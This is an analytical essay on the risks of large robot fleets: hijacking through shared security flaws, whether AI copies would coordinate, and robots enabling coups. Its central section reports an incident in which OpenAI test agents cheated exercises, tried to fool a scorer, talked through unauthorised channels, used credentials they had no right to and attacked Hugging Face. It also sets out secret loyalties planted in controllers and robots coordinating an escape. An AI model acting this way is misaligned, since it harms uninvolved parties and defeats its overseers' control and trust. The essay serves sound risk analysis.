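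SharkNinja, the manufacturer, received the report on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published his findings on 13 July, but fixed it a week later. The company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). SharkNinja made the repair on its own servers, so every vacuum was protected at once and owners had nothing to install.

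These are only single cases, and researchers tend to study popular products and publish what they manage to break. A broader picture comes from a public database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software, which the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises its first analysis:

| What the group counted | Number of flaws | Share |
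|---|---|---|
| All flaws assessed | 1,134 | – |
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| Flaws specific to robots | 255 | – |
| Open to attack over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 | 65.5% of robot flaws |
| With confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% of robot flaws |
| With possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% of robot flaws |

About half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Some of the other half may also have been fixed, because a maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. A flaw in a rare laboratory robot counts the same as one in a robot found in a million homes, so the figures don't show what share of robots an intruder could take over. The assessment of physical safety is the group's own judgement, not a record of attacks.

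Some of the unfixed flaws are in robots built for demanding work. Spain's national cybersecurity agency published three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, and its advisory listed no solution. One of the flaws could let an intruder on the local network cut off the robot's rightful operator, which would be a full hijacking. But the intruder has to get onto the network first, so hijacking thousands of robots this way would be much harder than hijacking one.

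### RAND's scenario

No one has reported a criminal or hostile state taking over a large fleet of capable robots, so concern about mass hijacking rests on scenarios. Vermeer and colleagues offer the most detailed one. They worry most about civilian robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and an on-board computer powerful enough to run AGI. An attacker who hijacked millions of these robots through a shared vulnerability would not need an operator for each one, because the robots could carry out malicious instructions intelligently on their own.

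Their example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones set off explosions among the fuel tanks, while driverless vehicles and locomotives block the highways and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might also be slow, because robots would have taken over much of the repair work and few people would be trained to do it.

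Vermeer and colleagues don't present this as the likely result of selling robots. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could contain the risks if companies applied them properly. They also distinguish a hijacked vacuum cleaner, which can spy on a family but do little else, from a hijacked humanoid, which could use almost anything it can do for its owner against other people.

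In this scenario, an intruder must reach many robots, make them do something harmful and keep control long enough to finish. A rough calculation shows how the first condition reduces the number of robots involved. It assumes that one maker built a third of today's robots, and that four makers share the market equally in the other two cases. The remaining percentages are guesses, and they are the same in every case.

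| Robots that remain | Share kept | Present stock | Ten-million case | Billion case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robots | – | 50,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| From the affected maker | A third or a quarter | 17,000 | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| With the vulnerable software | 60% | 10,200 | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| Connected at the time | 80% | 8,200 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| Charged and free to move | 80% | 6,500 | 960,000 | 96 million |
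| On which the attack works | 50% | 3,300 | 480,000 | 48 million |
| In a city of ten million people, if robots are spread evenly | – | 4 | 600 | 60,000 |

In the ten-million case, these obstacles together protect more than 95% of the robots, but the attacker would still control nearly ten times as many humanoids as exist today. They would be thinly spread, with about 600 in an average city of ten million people, which is fewer than the number of Waymo cars in the part of San Francisco that lost power. Rich cities might have ten times the average. One city's police could probably deal with a few hundred obstructive robots, but cities normally get help from their neighbours in an emergency, and few neighbours could send it if every city were attacked at once.

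### How well the obstacles hold

Differences between makers are the most dependable protection in this calculation, because a flaw in one company's server doesn't normally reach another company's robots. But brand names don't reliably show how much robots differ. Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs shared firmware, and two rival makers could buy the same controller or operating system from one supplier. If two of the four makers used the same component, a flaw in it could expose five million robots instead of 2.5 million.

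Differences between versions protect robots less reliably. A robot whose owner never installs updates will escape a malicious update, but will keep every flaw that the maker has since repaired. A flaw may also be so old that nearly every version contains it. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that the robot arm maker Universal Robots announced a critical flaw in 2026 that affected all earlier releases of its software.

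An offline robot is safe from a sudden attack, but an intruder who waits can still reach it when it reconnects. If each robot has an 80% chance of connecting on any given day, independently of other days, more than 99% will have connected within three days. Someone who controlled the maker's update service could therefore reach most of the robots that were offline or out of power on the first day. However, waiting gives the maker or an outside researcher more time to notice the tampering. Factory robots are better protected because firewalls usually keep them off the open internet.

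Breaking into robots seems to take less skill than it used to. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was using an AI coding assistant to help him steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller when he accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Updates have since fixed the flaw.

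The security company IOActive (2026) describes tests of an AI tool that looked for flaws in consumer robots. For each robot, the tool received only the product's name and access to the machine, with no documentation or earlier research. IOActive concludes that specialised knowledge is no longer a barrier to attackers. The company sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Azdoufal's accident supports it.

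AI can help defenders too. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given the code and no hints. Robot makers could use such models to find flaws before anyone else does. But they still have to repair the flaws, and their record on this looks much worse than that of AI software developers.

A hijacker who breaks into robots must also supply a controller that can carry out a complex attack. Researchers have talked AI-driven robots into dangerous acts, but striking a mannequin once is much easier than crossing a city and sabotaging a fuel depot. The best controllers today still fail at many household chores. The violent part of RAND's scenario therefore depends on a large advance in AI, which the scenario openly assumes. Hijackers could make robots stop or block a road without that advance.

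Makers can usually prevent future attacks by repairing a flaw, but repairs have often taken months. Unitree took about two months to fix its cloud service after Laflamme's report, and SharkNinja took 141 days. Each customer has to install the repair for Universal Robots' flaw, so some robots may stay vulnerable indefinitely. An intruder who finds such a flaw before researchers do could have plenty of time to prepare an attack.

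Once an attack is under way, the maker has minutes or hours to stop it. San Francisco is a discouraging precedent, even though there was no attack. Waymo suspended its service there more than three and a half hours after firefighters went to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. It kept control of its cars throughout, but a hijacker would try to block the maker's stop commands and might send false ones. A hijacked fleet that can't recharge will eventually run out of power, but many attacks would be over by then.

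With the present stock, an attacker who overcame all these obstacles would control about 3,300 robots scattered across the world, and would need human operators to make them do much more than get in the way. Victims could be badly hurt, but police could contain the harm by ordinary means. In the ten-million case, a hijacking could plausibly cause society-level harm if the robots were concentrated in a few cities or had much better controllers than today's. A shared fault that only stopped the robots probably would not cause such harm, provided people could still do their most urgent work.

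In the billion case, a shutdown alone could be catastrophic. If robots run the power plants, deliver food to shops and repair other robots, a fault that disables a quarter of them could stop essential services everywhere within hours. Few people would still have the skills to take over, and the repair robots could be among those that failed.

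## Checking whether copies would act together on their own

A shared fault or a hijacker can make a million robots do the same thing without any of them taking account of the others. Acting together on their own, without a fault, an intruder or a human commander causing it, requires more than behaving alike. People often confuse behaving alike, wanting the same outcome, and coordinating.

Robots behave alike when they respond to similar situations in similar ways. Hundreds of Waymo's cars did this when they stopped in San Francisco, and some blocked each other. Here, a robot wants an outcome if its controller keeps choosing actions that bring it about even when circumstances change. Robots that want the same outcome won't necessarily act together. Neighbours watching a house burn all want the fire put out, but each may assume that someone else has called the fire brigade. Robots coordinate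 when each adjusts its actions to what the others are doing or will do. They can do this without a shared aim, just as drivers going to different places take turns at a narrow bridge.

Identical behaviour can make coordination harder. If ten identical robots see the same box on a shelf, all ten may reach for it, and two that meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side and block each other. To divide up work, copies need something that differs between them, such as a serial number, and a rule for using it.

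### Why copies might cooperate

Copies of a controller come from the same training, so they have the same dispositions. If one would go along with a harmful plan in a given situation, the others probably would too. Each copy can also predict the others, at least roughly, by working out what it would do in their place.

Each person added to a conspiracy makes it more likely that someone will inform, but adding copies may not, because they may all make the same choice. If a plot needs 20 people and each independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is 36%. With 1,000 people, it is practically zero. If the plotters are copies, and there is a 5% chance that their training has made them all informers and a 95% chance that it has made none of them informers, the chance that none informs is 95% whether there are 20 copies or 1,000. This uniformity can also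 work in people's favour, since a maker who trains one reliably honest controller can copy it to produce a million honest robots.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, took the argument further in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He said this would amount to "basically 10 minds", which would get to decide almost everything. His figures allow for between one and 15 minds. The ten-million case has four minds by the same count if each of its four makers uses a single controller.

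A million robots running the same software may be easier to corrupt than a million people. But this assumes that the copies are in effect one mind, and whether they are depends on their goals and how they make decisions.

### A dilemma between two copies

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows why it matters that the robots are copies. Two copies of a robot have damaged a machine, and their owner questions them separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by blaming it. The table gives the payoff to the copy that is choosing, where higher numbers are better.

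| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 3 | 1 |

A copy gets one point more by defecting than by keeping quiet, whatever the other copy does. But each copy gets only 1 point if both defect, compared with 2 if both keep quiet.

An agent might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Let p be the chance that the two choices match. Cooperating then pays 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while defecting pays 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise:

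**value of cooperating = 2p**

**value of defecting = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p**

If p is the chance of a match, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 75%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 60%, these values are reversed.

Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what a choice causes. The copies are in separate rooms, so neither choice affects the other. If q is the chance that the other copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever q is, so an agent that follows causal decision theory would defect even if it were certain that its copy would make the same choice. Whether real copies would cooperate therefore depends partly on which kind of reasoning their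 training has produced, and their makers may not know which it is.

The 75% threshold also depends on the payoffs. The worse it is to cooperate alone, the surer a copy has to be that the others will cooperate too. For example, if the owner scraps a robot that keeps quiet while its copy talks, and that outcome counts as −7 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 91%.

Copies that share one goal would cooperate without this reasoning. Suppose both care only about the total of their payoffs. The total is 4 if both keep quiet, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Keeping quiet adds a point whatever the other copy does, so even an agent that considers only the effects of its own choice will cooperate.

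However, copies can share a goal without knowing when to act. Suppose an escape works only if at least half the robots join, and the owner scraps every robot that takes part in a failed attempt. A robot that wants the escape to succeed should join if it expects enough others to join, and otherwise wait. If the robots all expect the same choice from each other, whether joining or waiting, they will all make that choice. They can't work out which it will be just from knowing that they all reason the same way, but a message naming a day could settle it.

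### What could keep copies apart

Two identical copies of a chess program still try to beat each other, because each plays for its own side. Each robot's aims could likewise be about itself. If training rewards each robot for finishing its own chores, two copies that need the last free charger would compete for it. Such aims make a lasting alliance less likely, but the copies could still act together on a plan that benefits them all, such as disabling a monitor that slows them down.

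Copies also differ in their instructions and experience. A robot that has spent a year in a hospital has different instructions and records from one in a warehouse, so the chance that they make matching choices may fall below the threshold even though their controllers are identical. These differences are weaker protection against copies acting together if the robots don't learn from experience, because then only their current instructions and surroundings differ.

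Copies usually need a communication channel to coordinate, and people may be able to read any channel they use. An inspector could also pose as a copy and ask about the plan. To keep impostors out, the copies would need a way to check each other's identity and intentions. But a tool that lets one AI system inspect another could also help the owner inspect both. Copies that work for rival companies face a further obstacle, because neither company wants the other's robots to inspect its own.

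Looking for allies is also risky for a robot, because when it is the first to propose a plan, any robot that hears the plan might report it. Companies already use AI systems to watch other AI systems, though warnings protect people only if someone acts on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents without bodies overcame most of these obstacles. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and got into other organisations' systems. One of their targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

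OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

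Many of the agents had exercises that couldn't be solved in the permitted way, and they tried to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. Most seem to have joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

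For 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the investigators had an AI model list the reasons each agent gave in its written reasoning. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
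| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behavior.

Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others, but the agents were more generous than this suggests. Several ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own exercises, and one received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents working only on their own exercises and leaving the shared work to others. This counts against the idea that selfish aims would stop copies from working together. However, nearly all of the agents would have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer, and some volunteers had little to lose because they thought they had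 already spoiled their own chances. Another agent abandoned an experiment because it risked ruining the agent's own result.

#### Were they copies?

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Agents didn't have to run the same model to cooperate. The investigators noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggest that being instances of the same or similar AIs may have helped.

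According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In training, models can use an official tool to exchange information with other agents. OpenAI believes that this habit spread to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced it in rare cases. The incident is therefore weak evidence that copies cooperate simply because they are copies, but much stronger evidence that training models to cooperate can unintentionally lead them to do so in secret.

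#### Why some did not join

Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, 94% of them never used the message board. The exercise an agent received seems to have strongly affected whether it took part. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was thus about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were also more likely to take part.

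Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. Some of the roughly 500 board users that never joined had probably stopped running before the attack began.

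None of the agents is known to have told a human. In about 1,300 records of agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling one.

#### How well they coordinated

The agents organized themselves as well as behaving alike. They divided up the work, kept mailboxes and passed on their notes when they were about to stop running. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, so most of the group did not have to plan the campaign. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

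Cooperation also sometimes restrained the agents. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Other agents overwrote each other's work or lost their own runs in failed experiments. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none did.

The risk of being noticed did little to stop the agents. OpenAI reports that its staff linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board on 27 June, during an earlier run, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. The company shut down part of the system after an outage in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

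Some of this account may be wrong. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note.

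One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader responded that there might be a simpler explanation than a revolt, which is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and communicating with other agents was useful for that. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, because the agents often tried to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, this does little to reduce the concern about collective risk, because hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions without needing to be hostile towards people.

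### What experiments add

So much happened at once in the Hugging Face incident that it is hard to tell what mattered most, but experiments can change one condition at a time. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, made language models act as sellers in a simulated market and looked for collusion, meaning secret cooperation that harms someone else. Sellers that could message each other directly were more inclined to collude, which supports the objection that cooperation usually needs a channel. The tendency also varied between models and changed with oversight and pressure from authority figures, so a reassuring test of one controller is weak evidence about another.

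After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into infrastructure outside its exercise. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that two copies of the same model may make different choices if their instructions differ. But the test measured only break-ins, so it doesn't show whether agents with better instructions would have ignored each other's messages.

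In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So robots from different makers might misjudge the same situation in the same way, even though a flaw in one maker's server rarely reaches another maker's robots.

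Shared mistakes can also weaken supervision. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities improve. An AI system that supervises a fleet may therefore miss errors it would make itself.

Correlated errors show that models behave alike, but not that they share a goal or would work together. Such errors can still give a group a common reason to act, as the belief in a strict scorer did at OpenAI. They also suggest that models that aren't copies may make the same choices, and the chance of a match is what matters in the prisoner's dilemma.

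### What carries over to robots

Robots' controllers are software too, so the argument about shared dispositions applies to them directly. The lesson about training probably does too. Makers will want robots that help each other carry a sofa, and robots trained to collaborate might also do so when nobody intended it. Robots will also face impossible tasks, such as fetching something from a locked cupboard, and most of the agents went to the message board because their tasks were impossible.

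Robots may be able to communicate in ways that software agents can't. Two humanoids in the same room could signal by sound, by gesture or by moving a chair, even if their owner had cut the network link. These signals reach only nearby robots, so a plan would spread slowly unless the robots also shared a server. If a single program on that server controlled a thousand robots, they could act together without having to cooperate.

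Robots' bodies make joint action slower and easier to see. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, whereas robots would have to travel, keep their batteries charged and get past people who might ask what they were doing. But people who saw the robots might not realize what was happening, because a group of delivery robots on its way to a power station might look ordinary.

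There seems to be no published test of whether hundreds of humanoids with the same controller would help each other against their owners' wishes. It is also unclear whether months of different experience would make copies less likely to cooperate, or whether robots would give up their own tasks for the group as some agents did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could plan in words for days, but a controller that only turns images and short instructions into movements may have no tendency to contact other robots. A maker could change that with one update by adding a language model to do the planning.

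Joint action by today's robots is not a society-level danger. If one in ten can act without an operator, as assumed earlier, only about 5,000 could take part, and they are scattered across the world and run different software.

The incident gives a rough idea of how many robots might act together in the ten-million case, where one maker's fleet has 2.5 million robots. The 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the agents that OpenAI launched, and the same share of the fleet would be nearly 90,000 robots. But over 90% of the agents already using the board joined, and that share would be more than two million robots. The higher figure is probably too high even if every robot had a channel to the others, because most of the agents on the board had gone there looking for a way to cheat. Still, the gap between the figures suggests that a robot's access to the others could matter as much as its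 dispositions.

In the billion case, nobody could keep the robots isolated from one another, because robots that run mines, power plants and factories have to exchange messages constantly to do their jobs. They could use the same links to share a harmful plan.

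## Asking who gives the orders

A fleet of robots with no shared faults, no intruders and no aims of its own is still dangerous if its commander means harm. Better engineering doesn't help, because a reliable robot carries out a bad order as well as a good one, whereas commanders of human forces have always had to allow for people who might refuse an order.

### Why rulers have needed other people

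In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, without mutinying, which helped enough lawmakers get into the building to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the reluctance of the soldiers and police for that vote.

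Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. They may overthrow a government that badly harms the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders.

Governments have needed taxpayers too. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive, and it relies on most of them paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education under autocratic rule helped bring about democracy two generations later.

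Some governments already depend much less on taxpayers. These rentier states, as political scientists call them, get most of their money from a source such as oil, so citizens have less to bargain with and the ruler can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Binder expects full automation to put every government in this position, because machines would produce the wealth and do the fighting. He compares citizens to horses, which pulled ploughs and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

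Unlike horses, people have votes, property and courts. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy long before it found oil. Political institutions can evidently survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, even if that dependence helped to create them. But Norway is relevant to only half of Binder's argument, because its government could manage with less of its citizens' money but still needs them to staff the police, the army and nearly everything else.

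### How obedient machines could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They argue that coups have always required many people's cooperation, and that AI that can replace soldiers and officials would remove that requirement. They identify three dangers, all of which apply to robots.

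The AI controlling a group of robots could be loyal to whoever holds a particular office. A government might reasonably want military robots to obey the head of state, and a company might want its robots to obey the chief executive. But soldiers in most democracies swear loyalty to a constitution or a country, and have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. If the AI has no equivalent duty, the robots will obey a head of state who orders them to close the parliament.

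The second danger is a secret loyalty. Someone with access to training could make a controller that behaves lawfully in every test but later serves one person. The buyer, which might be an army, would not know. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on if they help to build later systems. In the ten-million case, a supplier who sold the same controller to two of the four makers could put a secret loyalty into five million robots without owning any of them.

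The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. With robots, this access could stay hidden for a long time. A maker could sell robots with an ordinary controller, keep a far more capable one for its own use, and install it in the whole fleet on the day of the coup. Until then, customers and inspectors would know only about the ordinary controller.

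A commander needs more cooperation when the robots need help more often. The table applies the earlier examples of a robot picking up items to one maker's 2.5 million robots in the ten-million case.

| How the robots work | Robots per person | People on duty at once |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers each robot | 1 | 2.5 million |
| The robot succeeds 99 times in 100 | 8 | About 310,000 |
| The robot succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000 | 800 | About 3,100 |
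| The robot never needs help | No limit | Whoever can send commands to the fleet |

A would-be dictator could not hope to find 310,000 operators who would all go along with a coup, but he might find 3,100. Making robots reliable enough to be worth buying therefore also removes most of the people who could stop the robots' commander. This can happen without anyone intending it, because every maker is already trying to reduce the cost of operators.

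Until the robots were self-sufficient, the people who supplied their electricity and spare parts could stop a long occupation by withholding them. But a coup may be over in a day, and refusing to repair the robots afterwards would do little to help a parliament they had already closed.

Replacing human guards with robots also creates a risk for the ruler. He can turn to another general if he suspects one, but he has nobody to send against a single controller that runs all the robots. If that controller has aims of its own, he will have armed it and removed the people who could have disarmed it. An attempted coup with robots could therefore leave neither the plotters nor the public in charge.

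### The "robot army" at Tesla

The best-known discussion of who should command a large robot fleet took place on a call with investors in October 2025. Elon Musk said he would not feel comfortable building Tesla's "robot army" without at least "a strong influence" over it, though he specified that he did not mean control, according to Futurism. IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction* reports that he also asked whether he could be ousted after building it.

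Musk was asking for more votes in Tesla, whose shareholders were about to decide on a pay plan for him worth up to $1 trillion in stock. Two firms that advise shareholders had recommended rejecting it. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reports that he called the firms "corporate terrorists" and wanted at least a 20% stake, to keep enough control over strategy without becoming too powerful. Futurism reported that he wanted 25% and held 13%. He probably used "army" to mean a great many robots, and nothing in these reports suggests that he meant to arm them.

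Tesla's shareholders approved Elon Musk's pay plan in November 2025. Musk will receive the full award only if Tesla meets targets that include delivering a million robots within ten years, according to *Elon Musk is betting Tesla's future isn't about cars at all* (Gold, 2026). Tesla's board estimated that completing the plan would give him about 29% of the shareholder votes.

A merger could give Musk far more voting power without any robots. In October 2026, he disclosed that Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX had set up committees to examine one, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. He has about 20% of Tesla's votes and 85% of SpaceX's, where some of his shares carry ten votes each. Analysts at the bank Barclays estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he would own about 37% of the combined company but have 56% of its votes. The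 companies have not agreed on terms, and Musk has said that holders of a majority of all Tesla's shares would have to approve the deal.

With 56% of the votes, Musk would have much more influence than he asked for in 2025. Shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive, so nobody inside the company can remove him as long as nobody can outvote him. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist quoted by IBTimes UK, calls the pay plan a distraction from "complete control".

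Controlling a company doesn't give someone direct command of its robots. An engineer has to write the update that changes what the robots do, and someone has to approve its release. Either could refuse or tell the authorities. Courts and regulators can also give orders to the company, even if one owner has every vote. But these checks depend on people, so a company that lets AI write and release its updates will have fewer of them.

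There is hardly a fleet to command yet. Tesla was still making each robot by hand at the start of 2026, according to Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project*, and engineers often operated the robots remotely at public events. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hands, durability and AI all still need work. But settling who may command a fleet is much easier before it exists than after a million robots are in use.

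### Is a robot workforce already an army?

RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological change, argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) that a robot needs a software update, not years of training, to learn a new job. A robot that stocks a warehouse could switch to guard duty in an afternoon if it had suitable equipment. RethinkX concludes that a country with enough robots to run its economy would have a military reserve larger than any human army in history.

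The article withdraws much of this near the end. It says "army" means only the capacity for one, since robots would still need weapons, protection against damage and secure communications before they could fight, none of which a software update would provide. It also cites American car factories' switch to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, but that example concerns production, and the switch took far longer than an afternoon.

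A reserve of ten million robots would outnumber the military and police of the United States by more than three to one. The country has roughly 1.3 million military personnel on active duty, three-quarters of a million reservists, and between 700,000 and 800,000 police officers, or about 2.8 million in total. But the robots would be spread around the world, and if a quarter of them were in the United States, there would be slightly fewer of them than military personnel and police.

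Suppose an American president wanted to use those 2.5 million robots against the public. The first share below is the one just assumed, and the others are guesses.

| Robots that remain | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In the ten-million case | – | 10 million |
| In the United States | A quarter | 2.5 million |
| From makers that obey the president | Half | 1.25 million |
| Strong and sturdy enough | Half | 625,000 |
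| With weapons or restraints, and software to use them | A fifth | 125,000 |
| Working at any moment | 80% | 100,000 |

A force of 100,000 robots on duty day and night would work as many hours as about 490,000 police officers, or roughly two-thirds of the country's police. If the guesses about makers, strength and equipment were each double the true figure, the robots would still match about 60,000 officers. This workforce is much less than an army, but even the lower estimate is equivalent to a large police force.

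Armed resistance would reduce it further. The United States has more privately owned guns than people, and a rifle bullet through a battery or a camera could put a humanoid out of action. If the force lost 1% of its robots a day, half would be gone in ten weeks unless factories replaced them. If robots last three years, as Todd assumes, keeping ten million in service worldwide takes about 9,000 new ones a day, far more than the 1,250 at most that the force would lose. But nearly all humanoids currently come from China. A Chinese ruler could replace losses from domestic factories, but an American president at war with his own people would depend on deliveries that China might stop.

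A ruler can benefit from robots without having enough to match the whole army. He needs them only for jobs that people might refuse, such as arresting judges or firing on a crowd, and human police can still do routine work such as directing traffic. A few thousand robots in a capital could be enough if the human forces stayed in barracks, but even 100,000 would probably lose if those forces resisted. The number needed for a coup therefore depends mostly on what the remaining soldiers do, which is hard to predict from the number of robots.

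#### What drones have shown

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what large numbers of cheap machines can do in battle. Ukraine makes well over a million small drones a year, most of which fly only once or a few times. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, credit small drones with 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. The drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army.

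The same study estimates that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, fail to reach their targets. Russian jamming cuts many of them off from their pilots. A drone that could finish its attack without a pilot would avoid this problem, so both sides have a strong reason to do without pilots. Until they do, the supply of trained pilots limits how many drones can attack at once, much as operators limit a fleet of humanoids. Both sides also need a constant supply of motors, batteries and explosives.

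Humanoids are poorly suited to this kind of war because they are slower and easier to hit than simple attack drones, and even the cheapest costs several times as much. They would probably be more useful in factories, where they could make drones without the workers that a war economy normally needs. Binder's argument about military power rests on this kind of production, since a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a populous one without it. A robot workforce might therefore be most useful to an invader for building weapons, and to a dictator for guarding the streets.

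RethinkX's military examples, taken from the news site Military.com, all involve four-legged robots. The US Marine Corps has tested some with remote-controlled weapons, including an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China showed a robot dog with a rifle during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. Several armies have also modified robots from Unitree, which says it did not authorise this. These cases show that soldiers can put weapons on a civilian machine. They are weak evidence about humanoids, and tests and exercises don't show how a robot would perform in combat.

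RethinkX also argues that a government will find it easier to use force if no citizen risks being killed in its service. That seems right, and it applies at home as well as abroad. In the billion case, moving a tenth of the robots to military and police work would create a force of 100 million, several times as many as all the soldiers in the world today, and the other 900 million could carry on with their jobs.

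### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process, in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and their competitors have to follow. Governments automate their offices, police and armies for similar reasons, and because rival states are doing it. Each step may look sensible and even popular, since crime might fall and public services improve. But with each step, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them.

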